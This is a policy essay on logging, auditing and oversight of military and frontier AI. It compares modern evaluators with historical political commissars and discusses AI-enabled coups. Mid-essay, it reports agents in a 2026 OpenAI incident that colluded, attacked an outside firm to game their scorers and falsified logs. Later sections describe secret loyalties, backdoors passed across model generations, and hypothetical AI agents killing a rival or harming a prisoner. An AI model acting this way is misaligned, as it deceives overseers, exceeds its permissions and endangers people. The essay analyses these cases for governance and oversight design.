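Suppose an army unit flies ten armed drones over a river crossing. At 02:14 the software classifies a truck as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. A captain approves. A sergeant watches the video as the drone closes in and can call off the strike. The drone destroys the truck, and the unit's computers store the whole sequence. Three weeks later an inspector from outside the unit reads the record, because villagers say the truck was carrying pipes.

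The captain authorised the strike, which could not go ahead without her permission. The sergeant supervised it as it happened and had the power to stop it. The computers logged it and the inspector audited it. Only the captain and the sergeant could have saved the truck, though the inspector's findings may change what the captain approves next time. Her approval resembles the countersignature the Red Army required in 1918, except that she belongs to the unit and nobody outside it has to agree.

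The captain could also authorise a category of strikes, such as those on any rocket launcher near the crossing until dawn. The software would then choose the truck by mistake, and only the sergeant, who is watching ten drones at once, could notice. The army could truthfully say that one person had authorised the strike and another had supervised it, although neither had judged whether the truck was a rocket launcher.

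### What a useful log holds

To find out what went wrong at the crossing, the inspector would need:

- the inputs, meaning the video, maps and intelligence reports the software used
- the exact version of the model and its settings, because an update the next day might classify the same truck differently
- the instruction the unit was working under, and who gave it
- the software's recommendation, including how confident it was
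- the human response, whether approval, refusal or a change to the plan
- the time between the recommendation and the response
- the outcome, including what anyone later found in the wreck

Recording who gave an instruction matters most if an unlawful order came from above. A log that starts with the software's recommendation would show that a captain wrongly approved it, but not that a general had told her to approve everything.

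A log can easily record how long a captain takes to answer each strike recommendation. If she received 60 recommendations in an hour, she had at most a minute for each on average. If the log shows that she answered every one within four seconds, she can hardly claim to have studied the video. The log also has to include the strikes she refused, or the inspector cannot tell whether she rejected any.

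### Tampering, retention and access

A log is tamper-evident if altering it leaves a visible sign. One common method gives each entry a short code, or fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose the entries are the numbers 14, 9 and 30. Each fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits, starting from zero. The fingerprints are 14, 07 and 79. If somebody later changes the 9 to an 8, the second fingerprint becomes 06 and the third 72, so the last fingerprint no longer matches the original. Real systems use a calculation with so many possible results that nobody can realistically find a false entry with the same fingerprint.

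A unit that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint. It therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to somebody it does not control, such as a court. Even then, the method protects only what the computers recorded. It cannot show that an entry was false when it was made, or recover what a camera missed while it was switched off.

Retention is how long the unit must keep the log. If the unit deletes entries after 30 days and villagers take two months to find a lawyer, the entries they need will be gone. Access is the right to read the log. An inspector who has to request it from a colonel in the unit's chain of command may receive only what the colonel chooses to send.

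### What armies have to record

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, a 2023 Defense Department directive, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, which is the closest the United States comes to certification before purchase.

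The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. By that test, the drones at the crossing are autonomous if the captain may approve a category of targets, but not if she must choose each truck. Changing an aircraft's settings could therefore change its class. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

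In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive and told the department to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". No update appears to have come out by early December. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that the order requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and forbids using them for unlawful surveillance. As she summarises them, neither requirement obliges a unit to keep a record of each strike.

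MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires teams writing software with AI to list the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Approved AI services must also let designated authorities audit their use. These rules could help the inspector work out how engineers wrote the drone's software, but they would not help him find out what happened at 02:14.

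Under stricter certification, outsiders would test a weapon's model before the army bought it. The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, and an army could make such an audit a condition of purchase. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI developers, defines four levels of assurance that a buyer could use to specify how thorough the audit must be. The certificate would still cover only the version of the model that the auditors tested.

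The Pentagon wants fewer and faster checks on counter-drone weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September telling the services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

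In 1918 an order needed a second signature to go ahead, whereas under Hegseth's memo an official must sign to refuse. This requirement makes sense if slow paperwork is leaving bases open to drone attacks, and the memo does not change the rules on when troops may fire. But the requirement also makes refusing riskier for an official's career than approving. With AI systems, someone must also decide whether a new version of the model is a material change.

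On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. An office under Owen West leads the project, which will probably influence both funding and testing priorities, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines in early December. Deadlines for fielding drones give the office a reason to keep tests short.

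Critics doubt that human approval means much when software proposes targets quickly. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked people in Gaza for attack. Based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, it said some had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. A log of response times could settle part of this dispute, but the public has not seen one.

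The Russian news site Life.ru reports on a US military document that would let AI begin an action while a human observes, whereas today an operator always decides. It also quotes an official as saying that no system now in use selects and attacks targets by itself. The site is a weak source on American doctrine.

### What police logs have exposed

Licence-plate readers are cameras that record which cars pass, where and when. The American company Flock Safety links the cameras of thousands of police departments and other customers. An officer who searches the network types in a reason, which the system stores.

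In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on search logs that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a public-records request. The logs contained more than 4,000 searches by police around the country that appeared to concern immigration. The site also reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched for a woman across more than 83,000 cameras and gave the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records that emerged later showed that his deputies had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus. In Kansas, a police chief used the cameras more than 200 times to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner.

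The logs did not stop any of these searches. They exposed the immigration searches because Danville's log included searches that other departments had run on its cameras. To hide its searches, a department would have had to stop every department whose cameras it had searched from releasing a log. Exposure also depended on officers recording their real reasons, and an officer who typed only "investigation" would have been much harder to catch.

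Some police software discards the record most useful for checking it. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio for officers to edit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep these drafts. If the final report says that a man reached for his waistband, his lawyer cannot find out whether the officer wrote that or the software invented it and the officer missed it. A California law passed that October requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, and to record who used the tool and what footage it drew on.

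The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include several kinds of police software, to record events automatically. Organisations using these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must show when the police used the system, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the match. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police from this rule.

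These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them until December 2027 for most police uses. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not require the army in the example to keep a log of its strike.

### What recorded messages revealed in July 2026

The fullest public test of such records so far took place at OpenAI, an AI company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. Some attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt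 (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including their written reasoning. The transcripts showed that many agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored them. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds but joined because they thought it would help the group. The researchers could read reasoning written at the time, though they could not be sure that it was always candid, whereas Soviet investigators had only a prisoner's confession as evidence of his motives.

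With two sets of records, the researchers could also test whether either was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts sent well over 95 per cent of the messages. However, many transcripts had gaps, and none gave the time of individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times.

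Some agents tried to falsify the record by editing the logs in their own workspaces, but this failed because OpenAI kept the real record elsewhere. Others found a way to make the real record show a command they had not run. The researchers found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All of these were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, but a false entry could also mislead a human inspector.

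The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. The researchers gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The copies produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and often took the agents' side uncritically. The researchers could not rule out that the copies had lied to them. An army with thousands of drones would have a similar volume of records, and its inspectors would probably also need software to read them.

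OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. The researchers said the report mentioned every important removal. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its model. Their seven questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR had argued in July that a proper investigation should look for root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

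### Who chooses, pays and removes the evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, each promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four assessors on 16 November.

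Outside evaluators work under varying terms, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe.

| Evaluator | Where | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
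| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview and may withhold information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A narrower assessment than METR had proposed |
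| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | Sees only models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

AI companies choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose well but set terms that fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo, one of the evaluators, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

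Evaluators are funded in different ways. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator with its own donors does not need the company's fees but still depends on the company for access.

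Because the arrangements are voluntary, a company could probably end one by declining to renew it. Apollo's lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one that lasts six weeks. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

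Governments can force companies to open their records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court could order OpenAI to produce documents that the company would not show an evaluator. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire their own independent auditors and publish summaries of the audits, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

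These arrangements cover the companies' models, training and safety practices, so none of them would put an evaluator at the river crossing. Anthropic does not let even METR see customer data. If the captain's army had bought the drones' software from Anthropic, METR could examine the model but not the record of the strike.

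## Which lessons carry over from human overseers to machine audits

METR's team has worked inside Anthropic only since October 2026, so experience cannot yet show how well such arrangements last. Armies have lived with political overseers for more than a century. The argument for learning from them has three premises:

1. A commissar and an AI auditor face the same problem, which is to check an agent whom the principal cannot fully observe.
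2. History shows which arrangements handled that problem well.
3. Whatever made those arrangements succeed or fail with officers is also present with machines.

If all three held completely, an army could apply the best historical arrangement to its drones. Even if they hold only in part, the history can warn designers about particular mistakes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes this point about a better-known precedent, arguing that we learn something even from finding that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly draws on the way oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data, without suggesting that AI companies share their motives.

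### Is the problem the same?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare making AI systems do what people intend with writing a contract. No contract can cover every situation, so an agent always has some room to do what the principal did not want. An order to hold a bridge leaves an officer the same kind of room that an instruction to attack rocket launchers leaves an AI system. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the comparison to AI systems that oversee other AI systems, where one system can also know things the other does not.

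The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the worst fears about AI agents do not fit the large literature on human agents. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) doubted that this literature could settle the matter. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal was less capable of reasoning than the agent. Most of the models also assume that a court will enforce the contract, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the results.

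This objection applies only partly to armies. A ruler usually knows less about war than his generals, and no court can enforce a contract against a general who commands a tank division. Carlier and Davidson themselves suggest that kings killed by their protectors may be a closer parallel than ordinary economic models. But Trotsky's military specialists were better than their commissars at only one trade, which a commissar could learn. The record contains no case of an overseer checking someone better than him at nearly everything, including deception.

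Machines also go wrong for different reasons than people do. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual tools for controlling human agents address motivation, such as a chief executive's wish to enrich himself at the shareholders' expense, whereas an AI agent often fails because it meets a task unlike those in its training. Disloyalty did not cause the drone to mistake pipes for a rocket launcher, so a commissar of 1918, who judged only whether an order was treasonable, would have had no grounds to stop the strike.

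This is a good reason not to copy the commissar's job description. It matters less for the broader comparison, because some overseers did check skill, such as the experienced captains whom the Chinese navy put aboard its ships. The premise also holds almost unchanged for the people who instruct the machines. A general who sends drones against his own government is the same sort of agent as one who sends a regiment, and an audit that examined only the software would miss him.

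### What the record can establish

The claim that history shows what worked is the weakest of the three, because none of the comparative studies separates the effect of political officers from the effects of purges and secret police.

Failures are easier to learn from than successes, because one well-documented case proves that a method of oversight can fail in a certain way, while showing that it usually works takes many comparable cases. The conspiracy that the Soviet secret police invented in 1937 is enough to prove that secret surveillance can leave a ruler knowing less than before.

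A past failure can help a designer decide what to build when it has a cause she can remove. Moving China's military discipline inspectors out of the department that managed officers' careers did not stop the bribery, but it removed one obvious obstacle to investigating it.

### How machines differ from officers

The third premise, that the same causes are at work, depends on which feature of officers made a device succeed or fail.

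| | Officers | Automated systems | Consequence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Reports and confessions, often by people with something to hide | Inputs, settings and outputs stored as events happen | He can reconstruct much more, if the unit stored the right things |
| Variety | Each man has his own faults | Copies of one model share the same faults | One error can appear in every unit at once |
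| Speed | Minutes or days for an important order | Often seconds | He may arrive after all the damage |
| Career and fear | Both influence conduct | Neither does by default | Threats work only on the people around the system |
| Values | Formed mostly before the army's lectures begin | Set largely by training | Training is a place to look for faults, and a place to plant them |
| Who audits | Another person | Possibly another AI system | The auditor may have the same fault |

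Fuller records let an auditor repeat a machine's decision under changed conditions, which no commissar could do with an officer's decision. If the log holds the drone's video and the exact version of its model, an auditor can run the model on the same video again, change one detail, and see whether the recommendation changes.

Training an AI system to fear punishment would create the conflict of interest that oversight is supposed to control. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer could therefore train a system to care about its own money or freedom, so that fines and shutdowns would deter it. But a system that valued its freedom would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

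### Approval in advance

Suppose that a reviewer must approve every strike a drone force proposes, and that she receives 400 requests an hour. (The numbers here and in later examples are illustrative.) She has 9 seconds for each request if she never pauses. In that time she can check that the request names a target and a place, but she can hardly compare the drone's video with a map, consider what else a targeted truck might be carrying, and ask a question. A commissar in 1918 could at least read a draft withdrawal order before the regiment moved.

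Giving each request three minutes would take 20 reviewers working at once and would slow the force, perhaps unacceptably under attack. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight is a better safeguard when errors are visible and people can revisit a decision than in a crisis, when information is incomplete and delay is harmful. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that human review of AI targeting already satisfies the rule in name only, partly because reviewers tend to trust the machine and cannot see how it reached its answer.

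One remedy is to send the reviewer fewer requests. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose compulsory human checkpoints at defined thresholds of escalation, with decision logs that others can audit. If 20 of 400 requests crossed the threshold, the reviewer would have three minutes for each. The other 380 would go ahead without her, so whoever set the threshold would make the real decision. The Chinese party committee's right to decide "major issues" has the same problem.

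Another lesson is to approve the weapon system rather than each strike. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certification before the military awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress know the conditions in which a weapon is most likely to fail. This resembles vetting an officer before giving him a command, but it suits machines better because a model stays the same until somebody updates it, while an officer may change his mind after his interview. A certified model can still fail if the enemy changes his trucks or the army uses it somewhere the testers did not consider.

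### Independent reporting

The zampolit could report to a superior without going through the colonel, but he lived beside the colonel and suffered if the regiment looked bad, so he had a reason to hide its problems. Software that counts serviceable trucks has no such reason to report 90 when there are 70, but the people who decide what it counts and maintain its sensors do. The lesson about capture therefore carries over to the staff of an automated unit, and to auditors who depend on a company for access.

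Reporting also loses much of its deterrent effect. A colonel might behave better because a bad report could end his career. An AI system has no career to lose, so it changes only if somebody acts on the report by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off. Kolt notes that monitoring identifies problems but does not prevent them, and warns that shutting down an AI agent can be damaging where much depends on it. An army in the middle of a battle may be unable to ground the drones that protect it.

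The reader of an audit report also has to understand it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that monitoring an AI agent requires a design that lets the principal observe and understand what the agent is doing. An auditor with a perfect log of numbers that nobody can interpret would be about as able to judge the agent's actions as Trotsky's commissar was to judge an expert's plan of retreat.

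### Covert watching

The machine equivalent of an informer is a test disguised as ordinary work. Both are hidden because behaviour under observation may differ from normal behaviour.

Some of the harm done by informers should be smaller with machines. If soldiers in heavily policed Soviet divisions showed less initiative because they were afraid, a system without fear should not have the same problem, but its human crew might show less initiative once they learned that any night's orders could be a test.

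When disloyalty is rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false accusations, and this problem carries over almost exactly from human overseers to machine audits. Suppose an army has 10,000 automated systems and someone has tampered with five so that they secretly obey him. A test that catches 95 per cent of disloyal systems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of loyal ones will flag, on average, 4.75 of the five disloyal systems and about 100 of the 9,995 loyal ones. Any one flag is therefore about 95 per cent likely to be false.

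The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the same pattern for people. It describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 security agency employees, ten of them spies, who take a lie detector test more accurate than real ones are likely to be. Between 95 and 99.5 per cent of those who failed would be innocent, depending on how suspicious the examiners were. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, so the share of guilty people among those tested mattered more than the quality of the test.

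An auditor can learn more by testing systems that already look suspicious, such as those with gaps in their logs. She can also retest the 105 flagged systems. If the second test had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, it would leave five or six systems, most of them disloyal. But a second test with the same weaknesses as the first would mostly flag the same innocent systems again. Similarly, the confessions against Tukhachevsky agreed because the same interrogators had obtained them.

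The example also assumes that the 10,000 systems differ. If they were all copies of one model, and any hidden obedience came from its training, either all of them would be disloyal or none would. It would then make more sense to examine one copy thoroughly.

### From false alarms to a purge

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, apply similar reasoning to Stalin's terror. In their model a share *α* of the population are enemies of the regime, and the police label each person correctly with probability *ρ*. The share of real enemies among those labelled enemies is

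*ρα* / (*ρα* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *α*))

If five people in 10,000 are enemies and the police are right 95 per cent of the time, fewer than one accused person in a hundred is an enemy. The automated systems do better because they wrongly label 1 per cent of harmless people, while the police in this model wrongly label 5 per cent.

In the published version of *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) conclude that a dictator who has poor information and cares only about his own survival will knowingly punish people who are not enemies in order to catch those who are. A ruler could instead demand better evidence.

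The archives show that incentives then made the errors worse, because the regime judged its police by whether they met their targets. In July 1937 it issued an order against supposed enemies in the general population that set limits of 268,950 executions and imprisonments, and it invited regional police offices to ask for more. By November 1938 the total was 767,397. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* describes the average victim of the terror as an ordinary person with a normal job.

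The police were filling quotas, so random error alone does not explain these numbers. An audit could also flag too many loyal systems if a company paid its auditors for each system they flagged. If the false alarm rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the auditors would flag about 500 loyal systems to find the same five disloyal ones.

A false accusation can end a person's career or life, so an army can tolerate many more false alarms about machines than a just state can tolerate about people. False alarms about machines still burden the investigators, who have to examine 100 harmless systems, and perhaps harm engineers accused of tampering. Investigators who find nothing in 50 cases in a row may not look hard at the next one.

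### Shared decision

A Chinese party committee brings several people's judgement to a plan, although careers and rank often decide how they vote. If five reviewers each make a wrong decision one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong less than one time in a hundred. If the reviewers are instead five copies of one model that share the same fault, they will all be wrong together one time in ten, so the four extra votes add nothing.

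Using models from different developers would help, though the models may have learned from similar data. After the attack on Hugging Face, an army also cannot assume that separate systems will act independently. Kolt mentions collusion as a risk when AI agents create other agents to help them.

Kolt thinks AI auditors may be needed to match the speed and scale of the systems they watch, but they are open to the same risks. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that read the records of that attack often sided with the agents, perhaps because of a shared disposition or because they read long transcripts poorly. Either way, people had to check the auditors' work.

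A person on a committee with four machines adds a different kind of judgement only if she feels free to disagree. Officers who shared responsibility for a plan had a reason to hide its failure, and she would have the same reason if she had voted with the machines.

### Shaping of values

Political work tried to change men who already had families, churches and opinions. Developers have far more influence over a model, so political work might be the method of control that improves most when applied to machines. *Synthesized Command & Control*, also by Annett and Giordano and published in Breaking Defense, proposes building the commander's intent into the software, because a veto at the last step comes after algorithms have already chosen the targets and positioned the forces.

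One proposed scheme divides a system's behaviour by how quickly it changes. The slow parts include the mission's aims and legal limits, and the fast parts include reactions to a new threat. A weighting function *W*(*f*) is applied to the system's activity *A*(*f*) at each speed *f* to give its observed behaviour *S*(*f*). In a risky situation, the weights could preserve the slow parts and damp the fast ones. The article reports no trial of the scheme, and turning "avoid needless harm to civilians" into a weight is probably harder than applying the weight.

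In Germany, Major Remer's loyalty to Hitler did not stop him from obeying the plotters' orders, which suggests that loyalty alone is not enough. An AI system that faithfully carried out its commander's intent would do no better if a usurper gave the orders. It would also need a way to check who was instructing it, which is a matter of security rather than values.

Auditors would also find it hard to confirm that training had worked. A model may give the right answers without having the intended aims, just as an officer may learn the right phrases without believing them. Auditors can question a model far more often than a political officer could question a lieutenant, but *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* notes that it is still difficult to measure how far a highly capable system's aims differ from its principal's.

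### Four rules for designing an audit

Auditors should be competent to judge what they examine. Trotsky's commissars had to infer treason from plans they could not assess, while the Chinese navy's mission commanders had done the captain's job themselves. Many competent auditors will have worked for the companies they audit, or hope to, and they may share those companies' assumptions. If the AI systems being audited surpass their auditors in most skills, the auditors will have to rely partly on other AI systems to judge them.

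The auditor's scope should be written down before a dispute begins, and should include the instructions people gave the system. Even a written definition depends on who interprets it, as Zhukov found in 1957 when the party leadership reinterpreted its own rule on criticising commanders. A detailed list has the separate problem that it omits whatever its writers did not foresee.

An auditor also needs direct access to a body that can overrule the people he audits. Zheltov's complaint succeeded because he could take it past his minister to the party leadership. Such access doesn't help when the higher body is itself the problem, as in August 1991, when the head of the KGB was one of the plotters.

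Finally, false reports should carry a penalty. Accusations multiplied in 1937 because accusing a colleague was safer than keeping quiet. Modern liability law can create a similar imbalance. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* explains that people who fail to supervise an AI agent may be liable for the harm it does, which gives a cautious company a reason to flag too much.

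This is the hardest of the four rules to apply. About 100 of the 105 flags in the example were false although the auditor had done nothing wrong, and punishing her for them would teach her to flag nothing. Only invented or reckless reports should therefore be punished, but someone has to tell these apart from honest mistakes, and a powerful developer will call every unwelcome report reckless. An AI auditor would not feel a penalty, so the penalty would have to fall on the people who built it or chose to rely on it, and they could often plead that they had not foreseen the error.

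## Whether the overseer serves the ruler or the public

Even a well-designed audit can leave the public in danger if the auditor serves the ruler instead of the public. An armed force can turn on its ruler, and a ruler can turn the force on the public. Rulers appointed commissars to prevent the first danger. A Red Army commissar in 1918 could stop an order because it was treasonable, but not because it would kill civilians. Commissars also helped rulers use troops against the public. In May 1989, for example, they pressed General Xu to lead his troops into Beijing.

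Even with loyal commissars, a ruler needed thousands of soldiers willing to shoot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what could happen if he no longer needed them. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, which is far beyond what AI systems could do in 2025.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

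The first risk is singular loyalty, in which AI systems are openly built to obey one leader or a small group. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. The head of state can argue that he is the lawful commander-in-chief, and the crisis gives everyone a reason to hurry.

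An AI system has a secret loyalty if it obeys someone in a way that ordinary testing does not reveal. A company's chief executive could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and the drones the company eventually sold to the army would behave perfectly in tests but still obey him. The army's inspectors would then be examining systems that were trying to deceive them.

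A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. The group might then hack the army's machines or quickly build its own weapons, even if no one in the army was already loyal to it. It would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to prevent anyone from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. One option is to keep the ordinary hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of machines. If forty captains each controlled 100 drones, a general who wanted to surround parliament with 2,000 of them would have to persuade twenty captains. The other option is to let large groups of machines act together only when several senior people approve, with more approvals required for bigger changes to their objectives and perhaps a veto for a court.

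Their other safeguards include:

- training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and to alert outside bodies when somebody asks
- giving auditors the training data, the code and the history of changes to the code
- taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training
- buying military systems from several suppliers that rely on different AI developers
- fitting autonomous weapons with an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement

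The paper admits that a leader on his way to power could remove many of these. It replies that a government cannot change a supplier's contract on its own, and that many people would seize power only if it were easy. The second reply is stronger, because a government that cannot rewrite a contract can still threaten the supplier. Nobody has tested either reply, since the machines do not yet exist.

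### How an obedience audit would approve the wrong machine

The choice of standard can decide the result of an audit. For example, inspectors might give two models of robot soldier 1,000 orders in the president's name, twenty of them illegal, such as an order to arrest the leaders of the opposition. Model A carries out all 1,000 and Model B refuses the twenty. If the standard is obedience to the president, A scores 100 per cent and B scores 98, so an honest inspector would recommend A, which has the singular loyalty that the authors fear. If the standard is to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, B scores 100 per cent and A scores 98.

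An obedience audit might still catch a robot that secretly served a company's chief executive, which would protect the president. But if only the president saw the results, he would also learn whether he could rely on the robots in a coup of his own. The paper notes that a head of state with his own advanced AI could ask it whether the army's systems were loyal enough, which would give him an assurance that Stalin never had about his generals.

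### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". In one scenario, set in 2032, an American president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her election rival, an order the law would require a human soldier to refuse. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers.

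Requiring AI to follow the law extends a duty that people already have. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) connects this proposal to agency law, under which a person who acts for someone else must still obey the law. Ghiotto (2025) argues that American soldiers should be the final check on a president who orders a coup or the killing of a rival. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity might protect the president from prosecution, but it would not make the order lawful, and soldiers must disobey unlawful orders.

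Threats of prison or a lawsuit do not restrain an AI agent, and its victims may have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that withholds a prisoner's medicine until his eyesight is permanently damaged. He could sue a human warden, but American civil rights law does not count the AI as a person, and the state may be immune from suit. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the government test agents before using them in sensitive jobs and reject those that do not follow the law reliably enough.

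It is harder to decide whose reading of the law the machine should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider several possibilities:

- **Its own reading.** The machine might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it.
- **A prediction of what a court would decide.** This ties the machine to a human authority, but some rules that bind the government never reach a court. The machine would also have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon.
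- **The president's reading.** An American president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. If robot soldiers had to accept them, he could declare an order lawful before giving it, and the robots would in effect be loyal to him alone.
- **A judge's ruling.** If one judge could change the conduct of every AI agent at once, people would put great pressure on that judge. The article suggests panels of judges chosen at random from across the country.

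A panel could hardly meet in the few hours a coup might take, so designers would also have to decide what the robots do while they wait. Staying in barracks by default would be sensible during a dispute at home but dangerous during an invasion.

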